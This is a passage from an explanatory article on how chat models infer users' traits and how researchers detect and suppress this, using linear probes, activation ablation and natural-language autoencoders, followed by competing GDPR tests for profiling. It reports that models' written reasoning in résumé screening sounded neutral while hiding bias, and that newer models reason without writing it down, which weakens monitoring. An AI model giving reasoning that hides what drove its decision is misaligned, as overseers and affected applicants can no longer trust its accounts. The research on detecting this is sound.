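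Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such inferences about themselves. On average, they reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but the participants wanted to hide them or saw no good reason for the system to have them.

Participants were generally comfortable with the company that runs the chatbot making and using inferences, including those who said they worried a lot about privacy, but they were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. This small group may be more relaxed than the public, because people who distrust such tools may be less likely to use ChatGPT regularly and share their chat history with researchers. Participants were also reacting to guesses that a research tool had made for them to inspect, which is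 less unsettling than discovering that a guess has been shaping the answers they receive for months.

Participants wanted different controls depending on what bothered them. Some wanted to stop the system from making certain inferences. Dash and colleagues tested one such control, a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it so that it reveals less about them. The tool prevented the sensitive attribution for more than 94 percent of the rewritten questions while largely keeping their meaning, but it is hard to see how it could help someone asking about their own insulin dose.

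Other participants wanted to correct or remove a wrong inference, which ChatGPT's memory summary allows for the entries it displays. Others accepted that the system knew something accurate about them but wanted to limit who else could use that information. Where personalized advertisements are available, ChatGPT offers a version of this by letting users keep memory on for answers but exclude it from ad selection.

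## Finding and suppressing a user model inside the network

ChatGPT's memory summary is written as text, so a user who finds a mistake in it can ask for a correction. But the information a model infers about a user while processing a message, if there is any, is somewhere in its activations, among thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read four user traits from a chatbot's activations, displayed the results next to the conversation, and let people change them.

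### Training a probe

The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that produces 5,120 activations per token at each layer. To train a probe, researchers need many conversations with users whose traits they know. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 artificial ones. In each, an imaginary user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.

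After the user's last message, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its final token. A probe multiplies each of the 5,120 activations by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the total would be 2.5, which the usual formula converts into a probability of 92 percent. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known traits as closely as possible. The researchers trained the probes on 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

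At the best layer, the probes were right 98 percent of the time for age, 94 percent for gender, 96 percent for education and 97 percent for socioeconomic status, so these traits were easy to read from the activations. But the test conversations came from the same models and instructions as the training conversations. A model instructed to show an imaginary user's gender will probably use stereotypes, and a probe can score well by detecting those. The unfinished sentence also prompts the chatbot to make a guess it might not otherwise make.

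Chen and colleagues avoided the problem with the unfinished sentence by training a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's message, when the chatbot was about to reply. These probes were still 91 to 96 percent accurate, so the information was available when the chatbot started its answer. That doesn't mean the chatbot used it, as the earlier experiment with signed prompts showed.

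The researchers changed the activations to test whether they could affect the answers. They wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and shifted the activations in ten layers first towards one group and then towards a contrasting one. They then had GPT-4 match each answer to its group. With the second set of probes, GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the trait. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot normally mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

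The Hawaii answer shows how the chatbot responds to a strong internal signal that the user is poor, but an ordinary conversation might never produce a signal strong enough to change the answer. Researchers can test this more directly by removing the signal that a real cue produces and checking whether the chatbot then answers as it would have without the cue.

### Showing users what the probe finds

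The dashboard, called TalkTuner, showed the most likely value of each trait with a percentage. Users could fix a trait at a value they chose and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's accuracy was about 78 percent, averaged across age, gender and education. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have done better, averaging more than 80 percent, because all 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were aged between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

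Chen and colleagues observed several cases in which the probe was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. For example, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot's activations matched those for a female user. This is some evidence that the probe was detecting something the chatbot used, although the talk about outfits could have caused both the probe's reading and the dress suggestions.

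Participants also found differences the researchers had not expected. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, a Maldives itinerary shrank from ten days to eight. Three said they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The dashboard was wrong about women more often than about men.

Most participants wanted to see the dashboard and use its controls, rating both at about 6 out of 7. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so other people might react differently. The man who got suggestions for dresses said he would have welcomed stereotypical suggestions for men. He wanted the chatbot to get his gender right, so ignoring gender would not have satisfied him.

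A company that offered such a dashboard would create a legal problem for itself, because it would be profiling its users to show them whether the chatbot was profiling them. A probe that labels every user's socioeconomic status is software for evaluating people, even on the narrow reading of "evaluate".

### Matched conversations about films

Yan and colleagues started from the changes that cues themselves produce in a model. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations matched by topic at each turn. One version includes a cue, such as a food, hobby or cultural reference, in each of the user's five turns, while the neutral version has a filler instead. Neither version names the user's group, and both end by asking for five film recommendations. The study covered nine groups, three defined by race, two by gender and four by age. It tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters,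 which is small by current standards.

The researchers measured the change in the recommendations in two ways. First, they calculated a distance between the two lists by comparing the films' plot summaries. Second, they had GPT-4o tag films associated with a group, such as *Moonlight* with Black culture, and compared the share of tagged films. One of the researchers checked 90 tags and agreed with 80 percent of them overall, but with only 63 percent of the age tags.

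Inside the model, they calculated what they call the activation contrast. This is the difference between the activations after the cued conversation and those after the neutral one, at the last token of the request:

Δ*A* = *A*(cued) − *A*(neutral).

The contrast is a list of thousands of differences. The researchers summarised it in one number by dividing its length (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) by the length of the activations for the film request alone. For example, a contrast of (3, 4) has length 5, so if the activations for the request alone had length 10, the normalized size would be 0.5.

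They averaged this number over the ten layers that seemed to matter most for the answer. To find these layers, they ran the neutral conversation but replaced one layer's activations at the last token with those from the cued conversation. They counted a layer as important if this moved the next-word probabilities most of the way to those of the cued conversation.

Conversations with a larger contrast tended to have larger changes in their film lists. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3 8B with cues associated with Asian users, where 1 would be a perfect match. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. It was at most 0.34 for cues associated with white users, which had no significant effect on any model's recommendations. It was mostly below 0.3 for cues suggesting an adolescent or an adult.

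This correlation is not very surprising, because a large difference inside a network often comes with a large difference in its output. It also doesn't show what the contrast represents. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model could recommend films on that topic without inferring the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the models infer an identity first.

### When cues combine

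Real users give several cues at once, so the researchers also wrote conversations with two cues for each of two traits. They compared these with conversations that kept the cues for only one trait and replaced the others with fillers.

The contrast for two traits together was roughly the sum of the contrasts for each trait. For race and gender on Llama, the best approximation was 0.84 times the race contrast plus 0.80 times the gender contrast. Across all the models and pairs of traits, such approximations still left about 30 to 42 percent of the combined contrast unexplained.

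With both sets of cues present, the recommendations changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate effects. If one set moved the film list by 0.2 and the other by 0.1, both together might move it by only about 0.2, rather than 0.3. One likely reason is that the list has only five places, so a film chosen because of one cue displaces one chosen because of another.

Sometimes one trait reduced the effect of the other. When a conversation with Llama suggested that the user was a Black woman, the share of films tagged for race rose by about 22 percentage points and the share tagged for gender by only 3. When it suggested a Black man, the share tagged for race hardly increased, while the share tagged for gender rose by 14 points. Such interactions were rare, with 12 significant results in 405 comparisons and none on two of the five models, but testing race and gender separately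 would have missed them.

### The ablation formula

To test whether the contrast affects the recommendations, Yan and colleagues removed it. They averaged the contrasts for one trait over many conversations, took out any part that pointed in the direction of the second trait, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction *v*. While the model was writing, they replaced the activations *h* at a few layers with

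*h*′ = (*I* − *a* *v* *v*ᵀ) *h*.

Here *I* leaves *h* as it is, *v* *v*ᵀ *h* is the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and *a* is how many times to subtract that part. For example, if *h* had only two numbers, (2, 5), and *v* were (1, 0), the part along *v* would be (2, 0).

- With *a* = 1, the result is (2 − 2, 5) = (0, 5). The component along *v* is gone and the other number is unchanged.
- With *a* = 5, the result is (2 − 10, 5) = (−8, 5). The component now points the opposite way and is four times as large as before.

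Strictly speaking, only *a* = 1 removes the component. Higher values cancel it and then push the model in the opposite direction. The researchers tried strengths from 0.5 to 5.

### Ablation compared with an instruction

They ran the ablation on three models with three pairs of traits, targeting each trait separately, for 18 settings in total. They also tried telling the model to ignore the user's demographics. At its best strength, ablation significantly lowered the share of films tagged for the targeted trait in seven of the 18 settings. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

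| Model | Traits in the conversation | Trait targeted | Ablation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | race, gender | race | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | race, gender | gender | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | gender, age | gender | −3.9 | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | gender, age | age | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | race, gender | race | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | race, age | race | −13.0 | −4.9 |
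| Qwen3 8B | gender, age | gender | −3.0 | +0.7 |

In the first three rows, the ablation had almost no effect on films tagged for the other trait, as a company would want if it had a reason to suppress one trait and keep another. But on Qwen3, targeting race in conversations that also suggested an age reduced the films tagged for age by about 10 points as well.

The table leaves out the 11 settings where ablation had no significant benefit, and the instruction did better in some of those. On Llama, the instruction did better than ablation in four of six settings, lowering the share of tagged films by 5 to 8 points. The comparison also favours ablation because it uses the strength that worked best in each setting. With *a* fixed at 1, the share of tagged films fell significantly in only three of the 18 settings.

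Ablation looks better when measured by film plots. It matched or beat the instruction in 16 settings, and its effect was up to 9.2 times as large on Qwen3. But plots are easier to change. At *a* = 5, pushing the activations by a similar amount in a random direction also altered the plots, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model. The random push did not produce the large falls in race-tagged films on Qwen3, so those falls are the most convincing evidence that the learned direction itself mattered.

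The disturbance did little harm to the models' general abilities. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points at *a* = 1 and 2.8 points at *a* = 5. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen3's score from 63.4 to 73.4 percent. Ignoring a user's race cannot help with elementary mathematics, so Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the changed format of the prompt. The instruction may also have affected Qwen3's film recommendations for reasons unrelated to demographics.

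Instructions also worked poorly in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, where they helped only with political questions. This may be because a model that simply continues the topic of Kwanzaa isn't using race in the instruction's sense, so it has nothing to ignore.

Suppressing a trait can also remove something useful. Yan and colleagues point out that a child may benefit from getting films suitable for children, and that ablating age could prevent this. They regard the method as a way to investigate causes and do not recommend it as a finished fairness tool.

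### Information that survives erasure

Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still find the trait after the ablation. A model that recommends fewer stereotypical films may still encode the trait and use it when the user asks about something else.

Concept erasure aims to remove the information itself. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats the process on what is left until no probe succeeds. A later method, LEACE, needs only one calculation. It makes the average activation the same for every group, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can't learn to tell the groups apart.

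A nonlinear classifier might still detect an attribute that a linear probe cannot. Suppose each user has two activations. For half of the women they are (1, 1) and for the other half (−1, −1), while for half of the men they are (1, −1) and for the other half (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so a linear probe learns nothing. But checking whether the two numbers have the same sign identifies every woman. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle do the same.

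Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, add a practical objection. INLP and LEACE were designed mainly for models that summarise a whole text in one list of numbers, and both methods need plenty of labelled data. A chat model produces activations for every token, and nobody has labelled each token by how much it reveals about the user's gender.

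### A fairer résumé screener

Karvonen and Marks applied a simpler method to hiring. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in names suggesting race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Earlier studies had found that one sentence telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove any bias in such tests.

That stopped working when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task, with a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers tried four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, but interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men in every model that showed a bias, including commercial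 ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. When models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, the reasons sounded neutral and never revealed the bias.

Removing names was not enough to prevent bias either. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, that alone could bias the decision. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white.

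To fix the problem in the open models, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race and another for gender by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. Plain ablation sets the component along such a direction to zero. In early tests, this damaged some models so badly that they could no longer give a valid answer, so the researchers set the component to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead. If the average component was 1 for men and 5 for women, every applicant would get 3. Zero would be outside the component's normal range, which may be why ablation damaged the models.

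With this change, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. MMLU accuracy dropped by less than 0.5 percent for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1 to 3.7 percent for the Gemma 3 models. The method also reduced the bias linked to colleges.

The college result is better evidence than the film recommendations that a model is inferring something about a person. In the film study, the researchers tested the directions on the same kind of conversation they came from, so the directions could have captured topics. In the college result, the directions came from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, yet they still reduced the effect of a line about Morehouse College. The model's representations of the college and of the racial signals in those scenarios seem to overlap. The shared element might be "this applicant is Black" or a looser association with Black people in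 general.

Karvonen and Marks cite another study whose method transferred less well. Erasing race-related information from two small models roughly halved the bias, but the method worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the trait it was trained to detect, so researchers have to think of a trait, such as nationality, before they can look for it. A newer type of tool describes activations in ordinary language without being told which traits to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of activations into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both for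 a close match, on the theory that the text must contain much of what was in the activations if the reconstruction is good. The trained tools recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, and their texts could mention traits such as the user's gender or occupation.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. Texts generated from its activations long before the answer began suggested that it mistook the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They traced the problem to training examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

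The researchers found the same pattern in conversations where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. But they counted how often the generated texts mentioned the language, and a mention could also mean that the model was preparing to write in it. To distinguish these explanations, someone could edit the text to describe a native English speaker, convert it back into activations, and see whether the answer changes. In a similar test with a rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, and the model's next line ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

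The generated texts also contain many false statements. General claims about the theme of a conversation are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. Claims about what the model has inferred about the user are much harder to check than claims about what the user wrote. The copy that writes the text is itself a capable language model, so it might infer that the user is a nurse from activations that reflect only medical vocabulary, even if the original model had not. The sceptic's objection to probes, that they may produce a guess instead of detecting one, therefore applies even more strongly here.

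Related tools called activation oracles answer specific questions about activations, such as which language the user speaks. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the oracles' scores shifted by about 10 percent when the researchers reworded a question. Asking whether the user is Russian also suggests an answer, so it is better evidence if a tool mentions Russian without being asked.

The amount of computation required is another limit. The tool writes hundreds of tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring. Another tool, the J++ lens, needs less computation because it reads out concepts with one linear calculation per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, and their tests concern the intermediate steps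 of a model's reasoning, not the traits of its users.

Anthropic has nevertheless used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, although it tries to confirm the findings with other methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down and their written reasoning therefore reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If that trend continues, written reasoning that never mentions the user's background will be even weaker evidence that the background didn't affect the answer.

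### What an auditor can do from outside

All of these internal methods require access to a model's activations. Outside researchers have that access for open models but not for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is why the ablation experiments on films used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Results from small models may not carry over to those models, since even the three small models in the film study responded differently to the same ablation.

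An auditor without access can still send paired prompts, as Karvonen and Marks did with the commercial models. The studies so far suggest how to do this well:

1. Choose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the trait, and add a version with no cue at all.
2. Signal each trait in several ways, such as a statement, a name, a dialect and an earlier conversation.
3. Combine traits, since an effect on Black women may not show up in separate tests of race and gender.
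4. Copy the setting in which people will use the model, including the company's own instructions if the auditor can get them.
5. Repeat the whole test with an instruction to ignore the trait, to see whether this simple remedy works.

If about half of all applicants get an interview, the auditor also needs roughly 1,600 independent answers for each group to reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points. Using the same résumés for both groups can reduce that number.

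Such an audit can establish that a cue changes the answers, by how much, and whether a remedy helps, but it cannot show directly whether the model has inferred anything about the user. The auditor could get closer with a test in which the user, after a conversation full of cues associated with one group, states that they belong to another. If the recommendations then changed, the topic alone could not explain the change, because the earlier cues would still be there. But the result would show only how the model reacts to a stated identity, not whether it had assumed one before.

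A company can do much more with its own model than an outsider can. It can train probes, ablate the directions they find and compare the answers, and check whether the effect remains when the topic changes. A data protection authority can also learn more than an ordinary outsider, because Article 58 of the GDPR allows it to demand the information it needs from a controller. If paired prompts showed that users who write in dialect get simpler answers, the authority could ask the company for any internal tests that might explain why.

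## Competing tests for where personalization becomes profiling

Even if a data protection authority learned from a company's internal tests exactly why users who write in dialect get simpler answers, it would still have to decide whether the company was profiling them. Five possible legal tests, none of them settled law, place the start of profiling at the use of a trait, an inference, the controller's purpose, the storage of a conclusion, or the impact on the person. The purpose test is closest to the wording of Article 4(4) of the GDPR, while the impact test uses a threshold that the GDPR applies only to automated decisions.

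### The trait test

On this test, a system profiles whenever a trait of the user changes its output:

1. A trait such as age, profession or health is a personal aspect.
2. A system whose answer depends on a trait treats the user as one kind of person rather than another.
3. Treating someone as one kind of person means classifying them, and classifying an individual is a way of evaluating them.
4. So any use of a user trait is profiling.

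A major advantage of this test is that outsiders can apply it, because paired prompts show whether a trait changes the answer without anyone needing to know what the model inferred or what the company intended. Some lawyers take a position close to this test. Akil (2026), in *Personalization Beyond Convenience*, calls profiling "an essential component" of personalization systems, which Akil says collect data, profile the user, predict what the user might want and display customized content. Mondaq's *A guide to GDPR profiling and automated decision making* also treats the definition of profiling as very broad and as covering processing without inference, but the guide relies on a sentence from the 2017 draft guidelines that the regulators later replaced.

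Akil's four phases fit a website that tracks its visitors for months better than an assistant that reads one message. Suppose a blind user asks for walking directions that don't depend on reading signs. Because the assistant uses a trait, the trait test implies that it has profiled the user's health. But the user did the classifying and the assistant only followed an instruction, so the third premise is false in cases like this.

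### The inference test

Users choose what to tell an assistant and can roughly foresee how it will use the information. When the assistant infers something about them, it produces information that they did not choose to give and that may be wrong. If the rules on profiling exist to protect people from such inferences, profiling begins when the assistant infers something the user did not say.

This fits the Article 29 Working Party's description of the risk, which is that profiling is "often invisible to the data subject" and creates new personal data that people have not provided themselves. The test also handles the blind user well. An assistant that follows the user's instruction is not profiling, but one that infers from typing errors that someone is losing their sight is profiling.

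One difficulty with the test as a statement of current law is that the GDPR's definition does not mention inference. The test also misses some clear cases of evaluation. Suppose couriers enter how many parcels they delivered each day, and software marks the lowest tenth as poor performers. The software only sorts numbers that the couriers supplied, yet it evaluates their performance at work, the first aspect listed in Article 4(4). Calling the label "poor performer" an inference would make "inference" mean the same as "evaluation", so the term could not help to define evaluation.

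In other cases the test covers too much, because understanding language requires constant inference. A model has to infer, for example, that someone who asks what to eat on the way to the station wants food that is easy to carry.

### The purpose test

The argument for this test starts from the text of the GDPR:

1. Article 4(4) concerns the use of personal data *to* evaluate a person.
2. The controller decides what it uses personal data for.
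3. So a system profiles its users only if the controller uses it, at least in part, to evaluate them.

The Working Party's guidelines support this, since they require that profiling aim to evaluate the person. A company can also apply the test before it launches a product, because it knows what it wants the product to do.

Companies may describe their purposes as more innocent than they are. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest a way to deal with this, though they are not binding and concern the AI Act, under which a system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk. The Commission would consider the provider's instructions, sales materials, terms of service and technical documentation together. A provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding a high-risk use in its terms while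 promoting that use elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises an assistant that "gets to know you" could hardly deny that it wants to find out what its users are like.

The purpose test works badly when nobody intends the result. Suppose a developer trains a model to give answers that users rate highly, and the model learns that guessing their education improves the ratings. A bank then uses the model to answer customers' questions, and customers get different answers depending on how educated they seem. Neither company set out to evaluate anyone, since the developer wanted good ratings and the bank wanted fewer phone calls. However large the effect is, the purpose test gives customers no protection until the bank discovers it and decides to keep it.

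### The storage test

Under the storage test, profiling begins when a system keeps an inference about the user or reuses it for something beyond the request. An inference discarded after the reply is like the passing impression a shop assistant forms of a customer. A stored inference carries over into later conversations and can shape answers to unrelated questions.

This test matches the everyday idea of a profile as a file on someone. It also fits the rights of access, correction and deletion, which are most useful when there is a record. The Working Party's example of a speeding fine based on long-term monitoring supports it too.

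Article 4(4) does not require storage, and a company could easily design around a test that did. It could keep only the user's messages and estimate the user's income from them again before every answer. The user could then get the same treatment for years without the company ever storing an estimate. A chat assistant already works somewhat like this within a conversation, since every reply depends on the earlier messages. A hospital chatbot that rates how urgent a patient's symptoms are has evaluated the patient's health, even if it then discards the rating.

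### The impact test

The impact test starts from the harm that profiling can do:

1. The law regulates profiling because it can harm people.
2. A song recommendation or a simpler sentence rarely changes anything important in someone's life.
3. Treating such cases like a refused loan wastes regulators' time and teaches users to ignore warnings.
4. So personalization becomes profiling only when the result materially affects the person.

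Regulators already make this kind of distinction for advertising. According to Mondaq's summary of the Working Party's guidance, advertising a mainstream fashion shop to women in the Brussels region typically has no significant effect, but repeatedly showing gambling advertisements to someone in financial difficulty may have one. The relevant factors are how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the company delivers the advertisement, and whether the people it targets are vulnerable.

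But the guidance uses these considerations to decide whether Article 22 applies, and both advertisements involve a profile. The Working Party distinguishes general profiling from decisions based on profiling and from solely automated decisions with serious effects. If profiling required a serious effect, there would be no general profiling. A data broker that labeled someone as pregnant or deeply in debt but had not yet sold the file would not have profiled that person.

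Akil argues that personalized content could contribute to a significant effect under Article 22 by narrowing the information people see. This narrowing would build up slowly over many recommendations, so it is hard to say when profiling would begin.

### The six cases

Three of the six cases come in several versions. The table covers the versions in which a background process wrote the note about the band, the service uses past chats to select advertisements, and the bank's staff accept the score without scrutiny.

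| Case | Trait | Inference | Purpose | Storage | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gets clinical detail | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dialect leads to a simpler answer | Yes | If the model estimates education or ability | If the company knowingly relies on the estimate | No | Rarely |
| Saved note about a band | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertisements based on chats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
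| Age estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Model scores an applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the bank keeps or reuses the score | Yes |

Only the trait test classifies the nurse as profiled, which counts against that test. If the service later uses her job to show her advertisements for uniforms, that might still not count as profiling under the inference test, because she stated her job herself. It probably would count as profiling under the purpose test, because the company is now using her job to predict what she might buy.

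The storage test implies that a bank hasn't profiled a loan applicant if it deletes the credit score after using it, which is very hard to accept. Almost everyone agrees that credit scoring is profiling, and deleting the score doesn't change that.

Only the impact test excludes the note about the band, because the note is trivial. If the user had asked the assistant to save it, the inference test would exclude it too, and the purpose test probably would as well. Advertisements are also harder to classify when the service bases them only on the current topic. Showing a mattress ad to someone who asked about mattresses requires almost no inference, but it uses the request for something other than answering it.

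Under the purpose test, the age estimate is profiling even if the company makes it only to protect children. Whether the estimate has a material effect is less certain. An adult who has to upload a selfie to get ordinary answers faces more than a minor annoyance, but probably less harm than someone who is refused credit.

### Why the dialect case divides the tests

The dialect case is difficult partly because the same simple explanation of compound interest could have three causes. The model might only be matching the style of the message, answering a casual question casually. It might estimate the user's education without the company knowing. Or the company might have discovered the estimate and kept it because users seem satisfied.

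The trait test covers all three situations, since dialect is a feature of how the person speaks. The inference test covers all but style matching. The purpose test covers only the one where the company knowingly relies on the estimate. Applying the inference test or the purpose test therefore requires evidence from inside the company.

The storage test excludes all three, which seems wrong at least for the company that keeps the estimate deliberately. The user's dialect is present in every new message, so the model can treat the user the same way again without storing anything. The impact test would usually exclude them too, because one simple explanation does little damage. But a pupil who gets simpler explanations from a homework assistant for five years may learn much less, and no test of a single answer would reveal that.

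On the intermediate reading of "evaluate", matching a user's style is not profiling, but deliberately relying on the model's estimate of the user is. Whether an estimate that nobody has noticed counts as profiling is still disputed. Calling it profiling would give users rights against a real judgment about them, but it would also impose duties on a company that may have had no way of knowing about the estimate. Excluding it would again give companies a reason not to test their models for such estimates.

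### When a topic becomes an interest

The evidence that models often react to topic rather than identity may help companies only in part. A model that never infers that a user is young or Black has not evaluated the user's age or ethnic origin. But it may still have evaluated the user's interests or personal preferences, which Article 4(4) also lists, because what people talk about is some of the best evidence of both.

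Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, describes a news site where users select topics such as technology or sport and then see articles on those topics, newest first. The site uses data about their interests, but only to carry out their explicit choices. Nannini thinks courts will have to decide whether this minimal processing is profiling or whether profiling requires some inference. A job board that asks which roles people want and refines its suggestions based on what they click is probably profiling them.

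An assistant that answers a question about football because the user asked one resembles the news site, since it is not evaluating the user's interests. If it saves the note "keen football fan" and later suggests a weekend in Manchester, it is much closer to the job board, because it has drawn a lasting conclusion about what the person likes from one topic.

The film experiments fall in between. Even if a model recommends films about Black culture only because a user mentioned Kwanzaa, it may have predicted what the user would like to watch, which is what personalized recommendations are meant to do. The company could then argue that the model reacted only to the topic and did not profile the user's race, but this would not show that it didn't profile the user's preferences. If the company stored the supposed interest, the record could also reveal the user's ethnic origin and raise the separate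 question of special category data.

A topic can also affect an unrelated answer, as when an earlier conversation about luxury travel raises the salary a model suggests. If the mention of expensive hotels only made larger numbers more likely, the model did not estimate an interest or anything else about the person, and calling the result profiling would require a very broad reading of "evaluate".

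### Nannini's profiling paradox

All five tests give a yes or no answer, but cases of profiling differ greatly in how much they matter. A music service that studies what people listen to may widen their taste, while a credit scorer helps determine who gets a loan. Both evaluate personal aspects, so both meet the GDPR's definition of profiling. Nannini uses these examples to introduce what he calls the "profiling paradox", in which useful personalization can carry the same regulatory burden as harmful manipulation.

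The paradox concerns the AI Act, under which systems that profile lose an exemption from the high-risk rules. Nannini argues that a broad definition of profiling made sense in the GDPR because it gave people rights over their data. In the AI Act, the same definition helps determine which systems carry the heaviest duties. Nannini objects that this confuses processing data about people with influencing them harmfully, and leaves no room for proportionality. It may also encourage companies to replace transparent personalization with opaque systems that don't profile. For example, an educational platform that avoids profiling could not detect that one student is struggling with mathematics and another needs harder problems.

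The paradox matters in practice only in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, which do not include music. In those areas, a university's course recommender may face the same duties as software that rejects job applications.

Nannini proposes that courts assess the risk of such systems by four factors:

- **Decisional weight:** whether people can freely ignore the output or whether it effectively determines what happens to them.
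- **Reversibility:** how easily they can change the outcome later.
- **Transparency:** whether they can understand and correct the system's picture of their preferences.
- **User agency:** whether they can adjust the personalization, override it or choose an alternative without it.

The course recommender does fairly well because students also consult advisers and the full catalogue, and they can change courses early in the term. Nannini concludes that it might not pose a significant risk if it explains its suggestions and lets students correct their profiles. Software that filters applications before a recruiter sees them does badly on all four factors. News recommenders vary, since platforms that offer a chronological feed give users more control. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, and the weight of each factor can differ between fields.

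Nannini proposes using the factors to interpret "significant risk" in the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Under the current text, however, a system that profiles loses the exemption, so a court that found profiling would never reach the factors. Nannini also suggests reading "profiling" more narrowly in the AI Act, so that it excludes systems that merely carry out explicit choices without inference or prediction. This would introduce a version of the inference test, which would help the news site but not the course recommender, because the recommender predicts what will suit each student.

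The factors are still useful for comparing cases. The simplified explanation of compound interest has little decisional weight, and the user can reverse it by asking for more detail. But it does badly on transparency and agency, because the user doesn't know a fuller version was available. A note saying "prefers simple explanations" that the user can open and delete would do better on both, even though it is a stored profile.

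### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, would more directly regulate the conclusions companies draw about people. They argue that data protection law gives people control over how companies collect their data but very little over how companies evaluate it. Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk inferences", which are those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are likely to, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

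Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose, and show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. A bank that judged creditworthiness by how people click on its website would have to explain why that is reasonable and disclose how far it relied on proxies for sensitive traits.

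People could then contest the inference. If a company wrongly concluded that someone did not own their home, proof of ownership should normally lead to a correction. A person can't disprove a prediction that they will default on a loan within five years. They could challenge the data behind it or supply more information, but the company would not have to change the prediction.

A German provision on credit scoring, no longer in force, offers some precedent for this. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and prohibited predictions based solely on a person's address.

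The proposal avoids some of the dispute about "evaluate", because the duties depend on what the company infers and how it uses the inference. The proposal would protect the loan applicant well, even if a human made the final decision. It would do much less for the user who writes in dialect. A company can justify an inference in advance only if it knows its system will draw it, and a chatbot may estimate a user's education without anyone having planned it. The estimate also might not be high-risk, since choosing how to explain compound interest is not an important decision, so the user would have to show that the guess itself invades their privacy or damages their reputation.

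### Contextual integrity

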